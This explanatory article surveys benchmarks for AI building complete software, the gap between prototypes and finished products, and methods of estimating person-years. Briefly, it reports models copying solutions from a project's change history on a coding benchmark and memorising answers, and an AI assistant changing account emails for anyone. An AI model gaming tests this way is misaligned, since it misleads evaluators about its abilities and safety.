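# Benchmarks for whether AI can build whole software systems on its own

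## What it means for an AI to build software end to end

Researchers now measure whether a language model can build a complete program without human help, a task they call end-to-end software development. A person states what the software should do, and a single AI system returns a program that runs. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Benchmarks for whole programs differ in what the AI receives at the start, which may be a sentence, a long document or a running program to copy. They also leave out parts of what a software company does, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which parts.

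### Code, specifications, tests and agents

A tennis club might use a small application to let its members book courts. A member opens a web page, sees which courts are free and reserves one. The application is made of source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as Python and that a computer runs. Even a program this small has several files, such as one that draws the calendar, one that stores the bookings and one that sends the confirmation email. A repository is the folder that holds all these files, usually with a record of every change to them. Many repositories are public, on websites such as GitHub, and benchmark makers draw heavily on them.

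A specification states what the software must do. The club's might include the rules that two members can never hold the same court at the same hour and that a member can cancel until two hours before play. An automated test is a short program that runs the software and compares the result with the right answer. One test might reserve court 2 at six o'clock for one member, try to reserve it for another at the same hour, and report a failure if the second attempt succeeds. Most benchmarks grade with hidden tests, which the AI never sees while it works, so it has to build from the specification and cannot write code just to pass the tests. Tests catch only the errors their writers thought to check for, so the double-booking test would miss a calendar that shows the wrong day.

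A language model alone produces only text. To build the booking application, it must also open files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent for this kind of work as a language model plus a scaffold that lets it use a computer's command line. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is an ordinary program. It repeatedly passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output to the model, until the model signals that it is done or time runs out.

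Scaffolds can affect the score. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 whole-program tasks in one scaffold and 12 in another. They ran each task only once per scaffold, so chance may account for some of the gap. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI tries to keep scaffold differences out of the comparison by giving every model the same plain scaffold, with the command line as its only tool.

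### The stages of a project and the stages a benchmark covers

The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, a standard guide to the profession, has separate chapters on requirements, architecture, design, construction (writing the code), testing, operations (including release) and maintenance. Benchmarks labeled "end-to-end" mostly cover the middle of that list.

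| Stage | In the booking application | In a typical end-to-end benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | The club settles whether guests may book, and how far ahead | The benchmark's makers have already done it |
| Design | Choosing a database and dividing the program into parts | The AI does it |
| Coding | Writing the files | The AI does it |
| Testing | Trying double bookings, odd dates, lost connections | The AI may test its own work; hidden tests set the grade |
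| Release | Putting the application on a server and opening it to members | Absent, except that some benchmarks install the program on a clean system |
| Upkeep | Repairing faults, adding a fifth court | Absent; other benchmarks cover it |

Definitions of end-to-end software development are broader than what benchmarks test in practice. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as automating the entire life cycle, from the first requirement to the delivered product, and gives "develop a 2048 game" (a number puzzle) as a typical request. In the paper's benchmark, however, the agent receives a requirements document that a language model drafted from the finished project's code and people then corrected.

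*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow with two steps. First, a person and a language model turn a project's goals into a concrete specification, and then an agent builds the software by itself. The benchmark measures only the second step. The agent starts with the specification and an empty folder, without internet access. The graders copy its work to a fresh environment, run the installation script the agent wrote, and then run the hidden tests, all of which must pass.

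The practical reason for starting so late is that no test can fairly fail an application for letting guests book if the club has not decided whether they may. Ding and colleagues therefore wrote each task's tests first and its specification afterwards, so that every tested behaviour either appears in the specification or follows from a standard convention. Half of the specifications are about 17,000 characters or longer. This makes the agent's failures much easier to interpret, but it also means that somebody else has already turned a vague wish into several pages of rules.

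Bhati (2026) argues in *Beyond Code Generation* that companies' software work starts earlier than a benchmark does, with incomplete requirements, and ends later, after security review, deployment, monitoring and maintenance. For reasons like these, a finished product can take several times as much effort as a working prototype. Some benchmarks do test maintenance. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-CI, SWE-EVO and SlopCodeBench, in which an agent makes a sequence of changes and an early decision can cause trouble later.

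### From single functions to whole programs

The first widely used coding benchmarks for language models used far smaller tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each call for one function, a named piece of code that does a single job. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. One function must add 1 to every number in a list, which takes a single line, and the OpenAI model Codex got it right in about 90% of its attempts. Another must undo a simple scrambling of letters, and Codex got it right about once in 200 attempts. It solved 28.8% of all the problems on the first try.

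Chen and colleagues also popularised pass@k, the measure that most later benchmarks report. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they drew a larger number *n* of attempts, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. They averaged this over the problems. For a single attempt, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of attempts that succeed. The Codex result rose from 28.8% with one attempt per problem to 70.2% with 100.

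Programmers seldom write isolated functions, though, and spend much of their time changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can do this work. It uses issues from GitHub, which users open to report a fault or ask for a feature. For the tennis club, an issue might read "cancelling a booking does not free the court". Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python repositories and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the issue's text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must return a patch, a list of lines to add or remove. The patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

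Claude 2, the best model of 2023, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model answered in a single response instead of working as an agent. In one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the issues, so poor search explains only part of the failure.

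Three years later, the best scores are close to the maximum. The usual version of the test is now SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The gap between first and third is four tasks. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

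Some of that 97% probably reflects memorization. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI considered such tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Yet Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must be passing most of the flawed ones. The obvious explanation is contamination, the presence of a task's solution in the training data, because every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Newer models may also have become better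 at guessing what a project's maintainers wanted, and a score can't show how much each factor contributes.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder successor, lost support within a year. Its solutions average 107.4 lines over 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines over 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped it a month earlier because some models were copying the solution from the project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

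These repair and extension tasks are also limited because, as *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out, they mostly assume that the software already exists. Somebody else has chosen the architecture, divided the program into parts and made the parts fit together. Whole-program benchmarks leave those decisions to the AI and involve much more code. The original projects behind E2E-SWE have a median of 7,360 lines, more than 200 times the average SWE-bench fix, although models usually write shorter versions. In ProgramBench, where the agent must reproduce an existing program from its behaviour, the originals are similar in size.

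Models that score alike on bug fixes can differ widely in how well they build whole programs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both score 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixes. On E2E-SWE, which tests whole programs, Ding and colleagues measured 43.1% for Sonnet 5 and 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kimi K3 is less than four percentage points behind Claude Opus 5 on bug fixes but 25 points behind on whole programs, where Opus 5 leads with 67.7%. The two evaluations used different scaffolds and settings, but these alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

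### The person-year

Lines of code are an awkward measure of size, since a good programmer may solve in 50 lines what another solves in 200. People who plan software projects more often count labour. A person-year is the work one full-time person does in a year, about 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), though estimation models use slightly different figures. If four programmers spend six months on the booking application, it takes two person-years.

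By this measure the bug-fix benchmarks are small. Vals AI sorts the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into bands by how long they would take a person. 455 would take under an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. Even if each of the other 497 took the longest time in its band, they would total about 480 hours, less than a quarter of a person-year. The tasks are also separate, so a model can pass them all without keeping one large design consistent for weeks.

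AI companies now describe their models' work by how long it would take human engineers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had done months of engineering work in days, in a codebase of 50 million lines. This unit measures human labour, and people dispute how well it applies to a machine that works differently.

### Who wants to know

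Forecasters of AI progress need benchmarks that leave room for improvement, and SWE-bench Verified leaves none. Benchmarks with longer tasks still leave some. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of long engineering problems, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Forecasters also care about these benchmarks because much of AI research consists of programming. A system that could build large software alone could also build many of the tools for training and testing its successors, which might speed up progress.

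Software buyers want to know which jobs they can hand over entirely to AI and how much that will cost. In the Vals AI results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5 and cost 10 cents a task, compared with $1.29 for Opus, so price may matter more than score for small repairs. It is less certain that cheap code leads to finished software. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which autonomous agents increased saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

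The size of the system a model can build alone matters to people who assess AI risks because it bears on how much the model could do unsupervised, including work its developers would not want done. OpenAI uses coding evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and warns that a flawed benchmark can misrepresent the safety case for a model. A model can score too low because the tests are broken, or too high because it has memorised the answers.

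## Why a working prototype is a small part of a finished product

A prototype shows a program's main functions working, but it lacks the reliability, security and upkeep that paying users need from production software. The best-known estimate of the gap between the two comes from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the design of OS/360, the operating system of IBM's System/360 computers, and in the book he tried to explain why the project ran late and cost several times its estimate. He began with newspaper stories of two programmers in a garage who had outdone large teams, and noted that any programmer could write code faster than the 1,000 statements a year that industrial teams reported. His explanation was that the programmers in the garage and the industrial teams were making different things.

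### Brooks's factors of three

A programmer working in a garage makes a program that its author can run on the computer where it was written. To turn it into a product that other people can run, repair and extend, the programmer must make it accept every reasonable input, run many test cases and write thorough documentation. Brooks estimated that a product costs at least three times as much as a working private program that does the same job.

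A program may also have to work as one component of a larger system. Its inputs and outputs must match exact definitions, it must stay within limits on memory and computer time, and its builders must test it with the other components in every expected combination. Brooks estimated that this also multiplies the work by at least three. Software that is both a product and part of a system takes nine times as much work as the private program, so the private program is about 11% of the total.

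Multiplying the factors assumes that the two kinds of work compound. If they only added up, each would add two units to the original one, for a total of five. One reason to expect compounding is that every feature added for strangers has to be tested against all the others. Ten features form 45 pairs to test, and twenty form 190.

Brooks had no measurements of either factor. He called the first a rule of thumb and described the book as essentially a personal view. Its productivity data are for other comparisons. At IBM, Joel Aron studied nine large systems and found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when the parts interacted very little and 1,500 when they interacted a lot. John Harr of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported about 2,200 words of code per person-year for language translators and 600 for control programs. These figures support the idea that interaction between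 parts slows programmers down, but they compare different programs. Brooks asked whether the control programs needed more people because they were complicated or took longer because they had more people. To measure his factors, someone would have to build the same functions twice, once for private use and once as a product.

The 1995 edition did not provide that measurement. In the chapter *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks restated the book's claims, described them as facts and "rule-of-thumb-type generalizations from experience", and invited readers to test them. Ballew's (2021) summary of the book gives the restated figure as "about nine times". Formal effort models, by contrast, are based on records of past projects.

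### From a weekend chat program to a sold product

Slack is a chat application in which a company's employees exchange messages in named group conversations called channels. A programmer could write a small version in a weekend. A user types a name, picks a channel and sends a message, which appears on everyone else's screen. The program runs on one computer, stores only users, channels and messages, and works well when five friends try it.

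Strangers then use it in ways the friends did not. A phone loses its connection in a tunnel and sends the same message twice, or two people in different time zones see a conversation in different orders. *No you can't build it in a day* (Di Chiappari) adds old devices and unusual browsers. AI-built software has the same trouble. *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a report on work with Anthropic's coding agent, calls a timestamp failure the worst single incident. When phone notifications stopped working, the agent searched through certificates and permission settings, although the fault lay in methods missing from code it had written earlier. *What Building With Claude Actually Looks Like* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a login fault that closely fits Brooks's second factor. The agent had built two features separately, and each worked alone but they failed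 together.

The weekend version lets anyone claim any name, so a finished product needs passwords, a way to recover them, and roles such as administrator and guest. Permissions are harder than they look. If only six people may read a private channel, then search results, notifications, file links and data exports must all enforce that rule, and missing it in one place exposes the messages. Large companies make such mistakes too. In 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Slow Down to Speed Up*, Meta's AI assistant would change the email address on any account for anyone who asked.

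As the number of users grows, one computer can no longer handle them all, so the company adds a second. A message that arrives at the first must now reach people connected to the second. To catch failures, the company also needs monitoring software that records errors and delays and alerts an engineer when they pass a limit.

Changes become risky once customers depend on the product. Suppose the company adds threads, which group the replies to a message. Millions of stored messages have no place to record a thread, so engineers must convert them without losing any while people keep writing, a process called data migration. Last year's version of the application must also keep working, because some phones still run it. Such work can take years. Slack spent two years moving its desktop application from one programming framework to another while still releasing new features, according to Willison's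 *When a rewrite isn't*.

Finally, customers want help pages, someone to answer their questions, and instructions for connecting their own programs. Large companies also want single sign-on, which lets employees log in with their company account and lets the company cut off access when someone leaves. Some need legal holds, because a company facing a lawsuit must preserve possible evidence. A hold has to override every kind of deletion, whether a user removes a message, an administrator closes a channel, or an automatic rule clears old files, so the programmer has to revisit each of those features to add it.

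Brooks's factors account for only part of the work between the weekend version and Slack, because they compare software "with the same function". Sixteen hours of weekend work times nine is 144 hours, less than four weeks for one person. That might be enough to produce a sturdy, documented version of the three-record program, but it would not be enough to add threads, phone applications or legal holds, which are new functions that would also have to be made sturdy. One developer built Chatto, a team chat application, over a year, which is about 1,000 hours even at half time, and it was still early in its development when It's FOSS's *Slack Who?* described it.

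### The fourteen-day copy of Slack

In early 2026 Nathan Cavaglione used Claude Code to build Slawk, a copy of Slack. *Coding is now AI Agent Management* (Cavaglione, 2026) describes running the agents like a development team. One long-lived session planned and delegated but never wrote code. Short-lived sessions each built a single feature, starting with an automated test, while other sessions tried the application in a browser and reported faults. Cavaglione also gave a testing agent access to a real Slack workspace for comparison. The project cost perhaps $20 to $30 in model use.

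Cavaglione remarks that the last 20% of the work takes 80% of the time. The agents spent three hours on 14 reported bugs, and half of that time trying to remove a star icon from the corner of the screen. The icon belonged to the browser extension that the testing agent was using, but the agents could not work this out, and Cavaglione had to tell them to skip it.

Slawk became famous because of a claim in Viktor Cessan's article *The economics of software teams* (2026) that agents had replicated "approximately 95% of Slack's core product" in fourteen days. Cavaglione's account of the build contains no such percentage, and no inventory of Slack's features from which to calculate one. The nearest thing to a measurement is a testing agent's checklist of just over 15 main features, all marked as passing. Such a list can show that the copied features work, but not what share of Slack they make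 up. The 95% is therefore best read as an impression of how much everyday use the copy covers, and the word "core" excludes most of the work described above.

Cessan acknowledged that a fourteen-day prototype lacks Slack's compliance work, data security practices and sales organisation. Programmers who debated the article in the Hacker News thread *The economics of software teams* thought Cessan had conceded too little. One objected that the list covered mainly work outside programming, when the prototype also lacks the scale, reliability and monitoring that programmers build.

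In *Claude's take on the Slawk Codebase*, published by Gleno, Claude graded Slawk's code B+ and praised its security measures and its 68 tests of the server code, but called it not yet ready for production. The most serious fault was in the guard that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords. Slawk keeps its count of wrong guesses in one running program's memory, so a restart sets the count back to zero, and with three servers an attacker could get up to three times as many guesses. Slawk's tests also switch off the limit on how many requests a user can make, so they do not show whether that limit would work in production. The software also kept no permanent record of administrators' actions, a record that large customers often require. A language model's grade is weak evidence of quality, but these faults are specific and concern what happens once the software is deployed.

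In reply to the 95% figure, a commenter on Hacker News wrote that a good programmer could build a Slack clone by hand in two weeks, but that large corporations would not buy it without legal holds, single sign-on, mobile applications and an interface for automated assistants. The commenter compared the clone to simple word processors that had the most-used 20% of Microsoft Word's features, and said most of the companies that sold them had failed. Another commenter added that each customer uses a different 20%.

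Even a small gap in features can matter a lot. Suppose a buyer requires 20 features, and each has a 95% chance of being in the copy, independently of the others. The chance that the copy has all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The odds are probably worse for a large buyer, because a quick copy tends to include the features everyone uses and omit those that only large buyers need.

This argument is much weaker when nobody intends to sell the copy. In the same debate, a commenter who works with utilities and manufacturers said some were considering writing their own replacements for software they rent, with only the functions they use. A company that does this needs only its own 20% of the functions. It still has to keep its messages safe and its servers running, but it can skip much of the generalisation that Brooks included in the work of making a product.

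### The weekend copy of Stack Overflow

Programmers had a similar argument in 2009 about Stack Overflow, a website where they answer one another's questions. Commenters on Hacker News said it was easy to write and promised to build a copy over the July 4th weekend. Pollack, who had seen the site's source code, calculated in *The One in Which I Call Out Hacker News* (2009) that retyping its 2.3 megabytes would take about 80 hours at 100 words a minute without errors. If designing and debugging took only ten times as long as copying, the job would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

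Pollack thought programmers underestimated the job because they saw the site as two database tables, one for questions and one for answers. For voting alone, the site must stop people from voting for their own answers, detect users who repeatedly vote for or against the same person, and give members more powers as their reputation grows. It also needs search, spam filtering, email notifications, moderation tools and translation.

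The typing calculation is no longer a strong argument, since a language model can write 2.3 million characters in hours. Agents can also build most of the listed features quickly once somebody asks for them, but somebody still has to know what to ask for. Someone copying a product can learn much of that by looking at the original. Several commenters raised this objection to Slawk, saying that Slack had already paid to find out which features people wanted. Rules against vote manipulation are harder to copy because honest visitors never see them at work.

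Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, argued differently from Pollack in Coding Horror's *Code*. Atwood agreed that the code was fairly trivial, although a team of three had been working on it for almost a year. Most of their effort to improve the site went into other work, such as answering support emails, speeding up pages, organising elections for moderators and asking users what annoyed them. Westenberg made a related argument in 2026 about copies of Hacker News, saying that the original site's value lies in fifteen years of moderation decisions, habits and trust. A perfect copy of the code would open with no users. This is a strong reason to doubt that the copy would succeed as a business, but it has little bearing on how much engineering a finished product takes.

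### Whether AI makes the rest cheaper too

Tests, help pages and deployment scripts are also text, and language models write them readily. If AI cut the cost of all this work by the same proportion as the cost of a prototype, finished products would become cheap too, but Brooks's ratio would stay the same. The ratio shrinks only if the cost of the remaining work falls by a larger proportion than the cost of the prototype. An example with invented savings shows this, using the prototype's original cost as the unit.

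| Effect of AI | Prototype | Remaining work | Finished product | Ratio of finished product to prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Brooks's estimate) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Both become 10 times cheaper | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Prototype 10 times cheaper, the rest 2 times | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Prototype 5 times cheaper, the rest 10 times | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |

In the third case, the ratio more than quadruples even though the finished product costs less than half as much as before. People who say the gap has widened and people who say AI has made production software much cheaper could therefore both be right. Di Chiappari argues that the gap has widened because a demonstration now takes hours, while turning it into a product takes as much work as before. Di Chiappari adds that agents create new work because they write code faster than people can review it and need their own documentation.

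Several accounts from 2026 support the second position. The founder of Orbyt, an online service, reports building it alone in 32 days with AI agents. It had 4,123 unit tests, 43 database migrations, 122 help articles and versions in 14 languages, and much of this is the work that separates a product from a prototype. Anthropic's *How a non-technical project manager built and shipped a stress management app* (2026) is about a founder who had never written code but got an application into Apple's App Store in just over a month. Kartik (2026), in *From specification to production*, describes how AI agents turned written requirements into a "production-grade enterprise platform" in four weeks.

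All three sources have something to sell. Orbyt's founder is promoting the service, Anthropic is promoting its coding tool, and Kartik writes for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds software for clients. "Production-grade" is the builder's own judgment, and four weeks is calendar time, which is a poor measure of effort without knowing how many people worked. The counts of tests and articles show that AI can produce them in bulk, but not that the tests catch the faults that matter. Slawk had 68 tests of its server code and still had a serious fault in its password guard.

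A stronger case comes from NRC Health, an American company that runs surveys for healthcare providers. Warner (2026), in *Production > Prototype*, reports that two of its engineers, working with AI, replaced an 18-year-old survey platform in 90 days, which is about half a person-year of work. Between 30% and 40% of the company's revenue depended on that platform, and the replacement is in production. Warner directs software engineering there and is not a neutral source, but the company had a lot to lose if the new system failed. It also had an advantage over a start-up, because it already had customers and knew what the old system did.

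### More code, fewer additional releases

Success stories cannot show what usually happens, since people seldom give talks about projects they abandoned. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study Bhati cites, offers broader evidence. It covers more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would already be using AI privately.

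Developers who had adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote far more code, but the increase shrank at each step towards a finished release:

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
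| Releases | 1.3 times |

The rows for commits and releases correspond to the 180% and 30% increases that Bhati quotes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If it were 1 or above, an unlimited supply of code could raise output without limit. They estimate it at 0.25, which means the gain has an upper limit.

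A single stage with equal weights shows how little output can grow when code increases but human effort doesn't. With *C* for code and *H* for human effort, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 gives an output of (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), which is 1 when both equal 1. If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even with infinite code, it would reach only 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration, and the study's own model chains several stages together.

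The results fit the view that AI has sped up writing code more than the work that follows. But they do not measure Brooks's ratio, which compares hours of labour on the same functions, because a commit is not a prototype and a GitHub release may be anything from a commercial product to a minor update. Developers made more than twice as many commits per release as before, but each release may have contained more. Some may also have used AI to write small programs for their own use, which would lower the share of code that reaches users without making products harder to finish.

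Demirer and colleagues also looked at four application marketplaces. New applications had become more common since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. A growing share did not attract even a modest number of users. The new applications may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data do not show which.

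The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use and most of the software they sell to other companies. The NRC Health and Thoughtworks projects would probably not appear in it, so those accounts and the 30% figure do not contradict each other. A direct test of the ratio would record the hours teams spend on a first working version and on everything afterwards, for similar products built with and without AI.

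## How person-years of software are estimated

Few teams publish the hours they spend on a program, so most person-year figures for existing software are later estimates based on the number of staff, a list of functions or the length of the code. Two methods can give estimates more than ten times apart for the same program, partly because of error and partly because people use "person-years" to mean very different quantities.

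### Four meanings of "it took N person-years"

Four programmers together spent two person-years on the first release of the tennis club's booking application. If one programmer then maintains it for five years, fixing faults and adding or removing features, the total comes to seven person-years.

A new team could rebuild the current version for much less, because it can look at the finished application, skip the abandoned ideas and use newer libraries of ready-made code. But customers have little reason to leave the old application for an exact copy. To win them over, a rival must also import their old bookings, connect to the same payment service and do something better.

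| Quantity | What it includes | Person-years (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Everything up to opening day | 2 |
| All work to date | The first release, later repairs and additions, and features since removed | 7 |
| Rebuilding the current version | Only what survives today, with the original to look at | 1 |
| A product customers would switch to | The rebuild, plus moving their data, matching their connections and improving on the original | 3 |

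If an AI rebuilt the application in a day, the AI's makers could advertise that it had done either one person-year of work or seven. One is the better figure, because the AI did not have to find out which features the club wanted. People arguing over Slawk, a copy of Slack built in fourteen days, confused two of these quantities. Slawk's builder had rebuilt part of Slack, while the programmers who brought up legal holds and single sign-on were talking about a product that Slack's customers would switch to.

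In *The Linux Kernel*, David Wheeler (2004) distinguishes the effort needed to rebuild software from the effort people actually put into it. Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, often write several competing versions of a feature, measure them and keep the best. An estimate of the effort to rebuild leaves out the work on the rejected versions. A rebuild can still take more effort than the first release did, because a program that has grown for twenty years may be many times its original size.

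### Records, function points and expert judgement

The most direct method is to multiply the number of people by the time they worked. Brooks used it in *The Mythical Man-Month* to estimate that designing, building and documenting OS/360 took roughly 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. That total includes writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries, so the figure for programmers alone would be lower.

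Time sheets show what people worked on, but outsiders rarely see them and have to use headcount, which is easy to misread. A company that employs 200 engineers for five years has paid for 1,000 person-years, but some of that time went to running servers, helping customers or building products that the company later cancelled.

Function points measure a program by what it does for its users. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced them in the late 1970s. An estimator counts five kinds of item: the inputs a program accepts, the outputs it produces, the queries it answers, the groups of data it keeps, and the groups of data it reads from other systems. Each item is weighted by its complexity, and items of average complexity usually get weights of 4, 5, 4, 10 and 7, in that order.

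The booking application might have three inputs (joining, booking and cancelling), two outputs (a confirmation email and a monthly report), one query (the calendar), three groups of data (members, courts and bookings) and one outside source (the payment service). That makes 12 + 10 + 4 + 30 + 7 = 63 function points. If the first release took 4,000 hours, the team spent about 63 hours on each point, and it can use that rate to estimate its next project.

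The count does not depend on the programming language or the number of lines of code, and a team can make it before writing any code. But it does not reflect how hard the program's internal logic is to write. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, has few inputs and outputs but can take years to write.

An experienced engineer can also look at a program and estimate how long it would take to write. This method can account for difficulty that a count misses, and it needs no records. But engineers disagree, and the only way to check their estimates is to do the work and time it.

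### Boehm's formula

Estimates based on code size are popular because anyone who has the code can make one in minutes. *Software development cost estimation approaches* (Boehm et al.) traces significant work on estimation formulas to a 1965 study of 104 attributes of 169 projects. The best-known formula is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. He fitted it to records of 63 projects of 2,000 to 100,000 lines of code at the aerospace company TRW.

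The simplest version, basic COCOMO, needs only the number of thousands of lines of code (KLOC). Effort in person-months is *a* × KLOC^*b*, with constants that depend on the type of project:

| Type of project | Formula for person-months | Result for 16,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Organic: a small team in a familiar setting, with requirements it can negotiate | 2.4 × KLOC^1.05 | 44 person-months (3.7 person-years) |
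| Semidetached: between the other two | 3.0 × KLOC^1.12 | 67 person-months (5.6 person-years) |
| Embedded: tight constraints that the team cannot negotiate | 3.6 × KLOC^1.20 | 100 person-months (8.4 person-years) |

Because the exponents are above 1, effort grows faster than size. Doubling the code multiplies the effort by 2.07 in an organic project and by 2.30 in an embedded one. Boehm's person-month has 152 working hours, so his person-year has 1,824 hours, a little under the usual 2,000.

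*More Than a Gigabuck* (Wheeler, 2001) explains that basic COCOMO estimates cover the work from product design through integration testing, including management and user manuals. They exclude deciding what the software must do and maintaining it after release. The formula therefore best matches the effort of building a first release whose requirements are already settled, or of a rebuild by a conventional team.

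### Pricing Linux

Wheeler used the formula to estimate what it would cost to rebuild Red Hat Linux 7.1, a 2001 distribution. A distribution packages the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs, such as a web browser and a database. His tool SLOCCount counted over 30 million lines, excluding blank lines and comments. Using Basic COCOMO, he estimated the effort at about 8,000 person-years. At an average programmer's salary of $56,286, multiplied by 2.4 for offices, equipment and other overheads, this came to more than a billion dollars.

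Wheeler's count excluded duplicate files, code generated by other programs, and the scripts that assemble each package. SLOCCount could not read some languages, including the JavaScript in the Mozilla browser. COCOMO makes no allowance for fonts or for translating a program's messages and manuals, so Wheeler concluded that the true cost might be higher.

Wheeler estimated each package separately and added up the results, on the grounds that separate groups had written them. This also lowered the total, since the same formula would give about 10,000 person-years for the 30 million lines as a single program. The Linux Foundation later applied Wheeler's method to the Fedora 9 distribution, which has 204.5 million lines, and estimated nearly 60,000 person-years and $10.8 billion.

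The type of project matters even more. In 2004 the kernel developer Ingo Molnar ran SLOCCount on the Linux kernel, which had about 4.3 million lines. With the default organic constants, it gave 1,303 person-years. Wheeler thought a kernel was too hard for those constants and classed it as semidetached, which multiplied the effort by 2.2. He then used intermediate COCOMO, a version that adjusts the result with ratings for 15 factors, such as the program's complexity and the programmers' skill. The ratings multiplied the effort by another 1.55, bringing the total to 4,529 person-years, about three and a half times Molnar's figure for the same code.

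### How large the errors are

Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested four estimation models, including COCOMO and function points, against records of actual effort from 15 finished projects at a consulting company. The projects were mostly business programs written in COBOL and averaged about 200,000 lines. Kemerer measured the error of each estimate by dividing its difference from the actual effort by the actual effort.

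The average errors ranged from 85% to 772%, and many were between 500% and 600%. An estimate that is 600% too high is seven times the real figure. The two models that did not use lines of code had smaller errors, but Kemerer thought this was probably because their makers had developed them on similar business software. His test also favored the line-based models, because he gave them the exact length of the finished code, which a manager planning a project has to guess.

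The models did much better after Kemerer calibrated them to the company's own records, and the best of them then explained 88% of the variation in effort. So a formula can be useful inside a company that has kept records of similar work, and badly wrong elsewhere. Boehm and his co-workers accepted part of this criticism in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced the successor model, COCOMO II. They wrote that the original model had suited custom software built to a specification, but had become increasingly difficult to use for business software.

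### Commercial products

The code of most commercial products is private, so outsiders can't use COCOMO, which needs a line count, unless the company announces one. They can still multiply headcount by time, ask engineers for their judgement, or count function points from the screens and reports they can see. Function point counts give the largest weights to groups of data inside the product, which are harder to count from outside.

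Published estimates for commercial products use very different methods. Brooks, who had managed the OS/360 project, put it at 5,000 person-years. The figure of 8,000 person-years for Red Hat Linux 7.1, which Red Hat sold although its code was public, came from a formula, and no one had recorded the effort of the thousands of people who wrote it. It estimates the effort a hypothetical rebuild would take, so it isn't directly comparable to Brooks's figure for work that people did.

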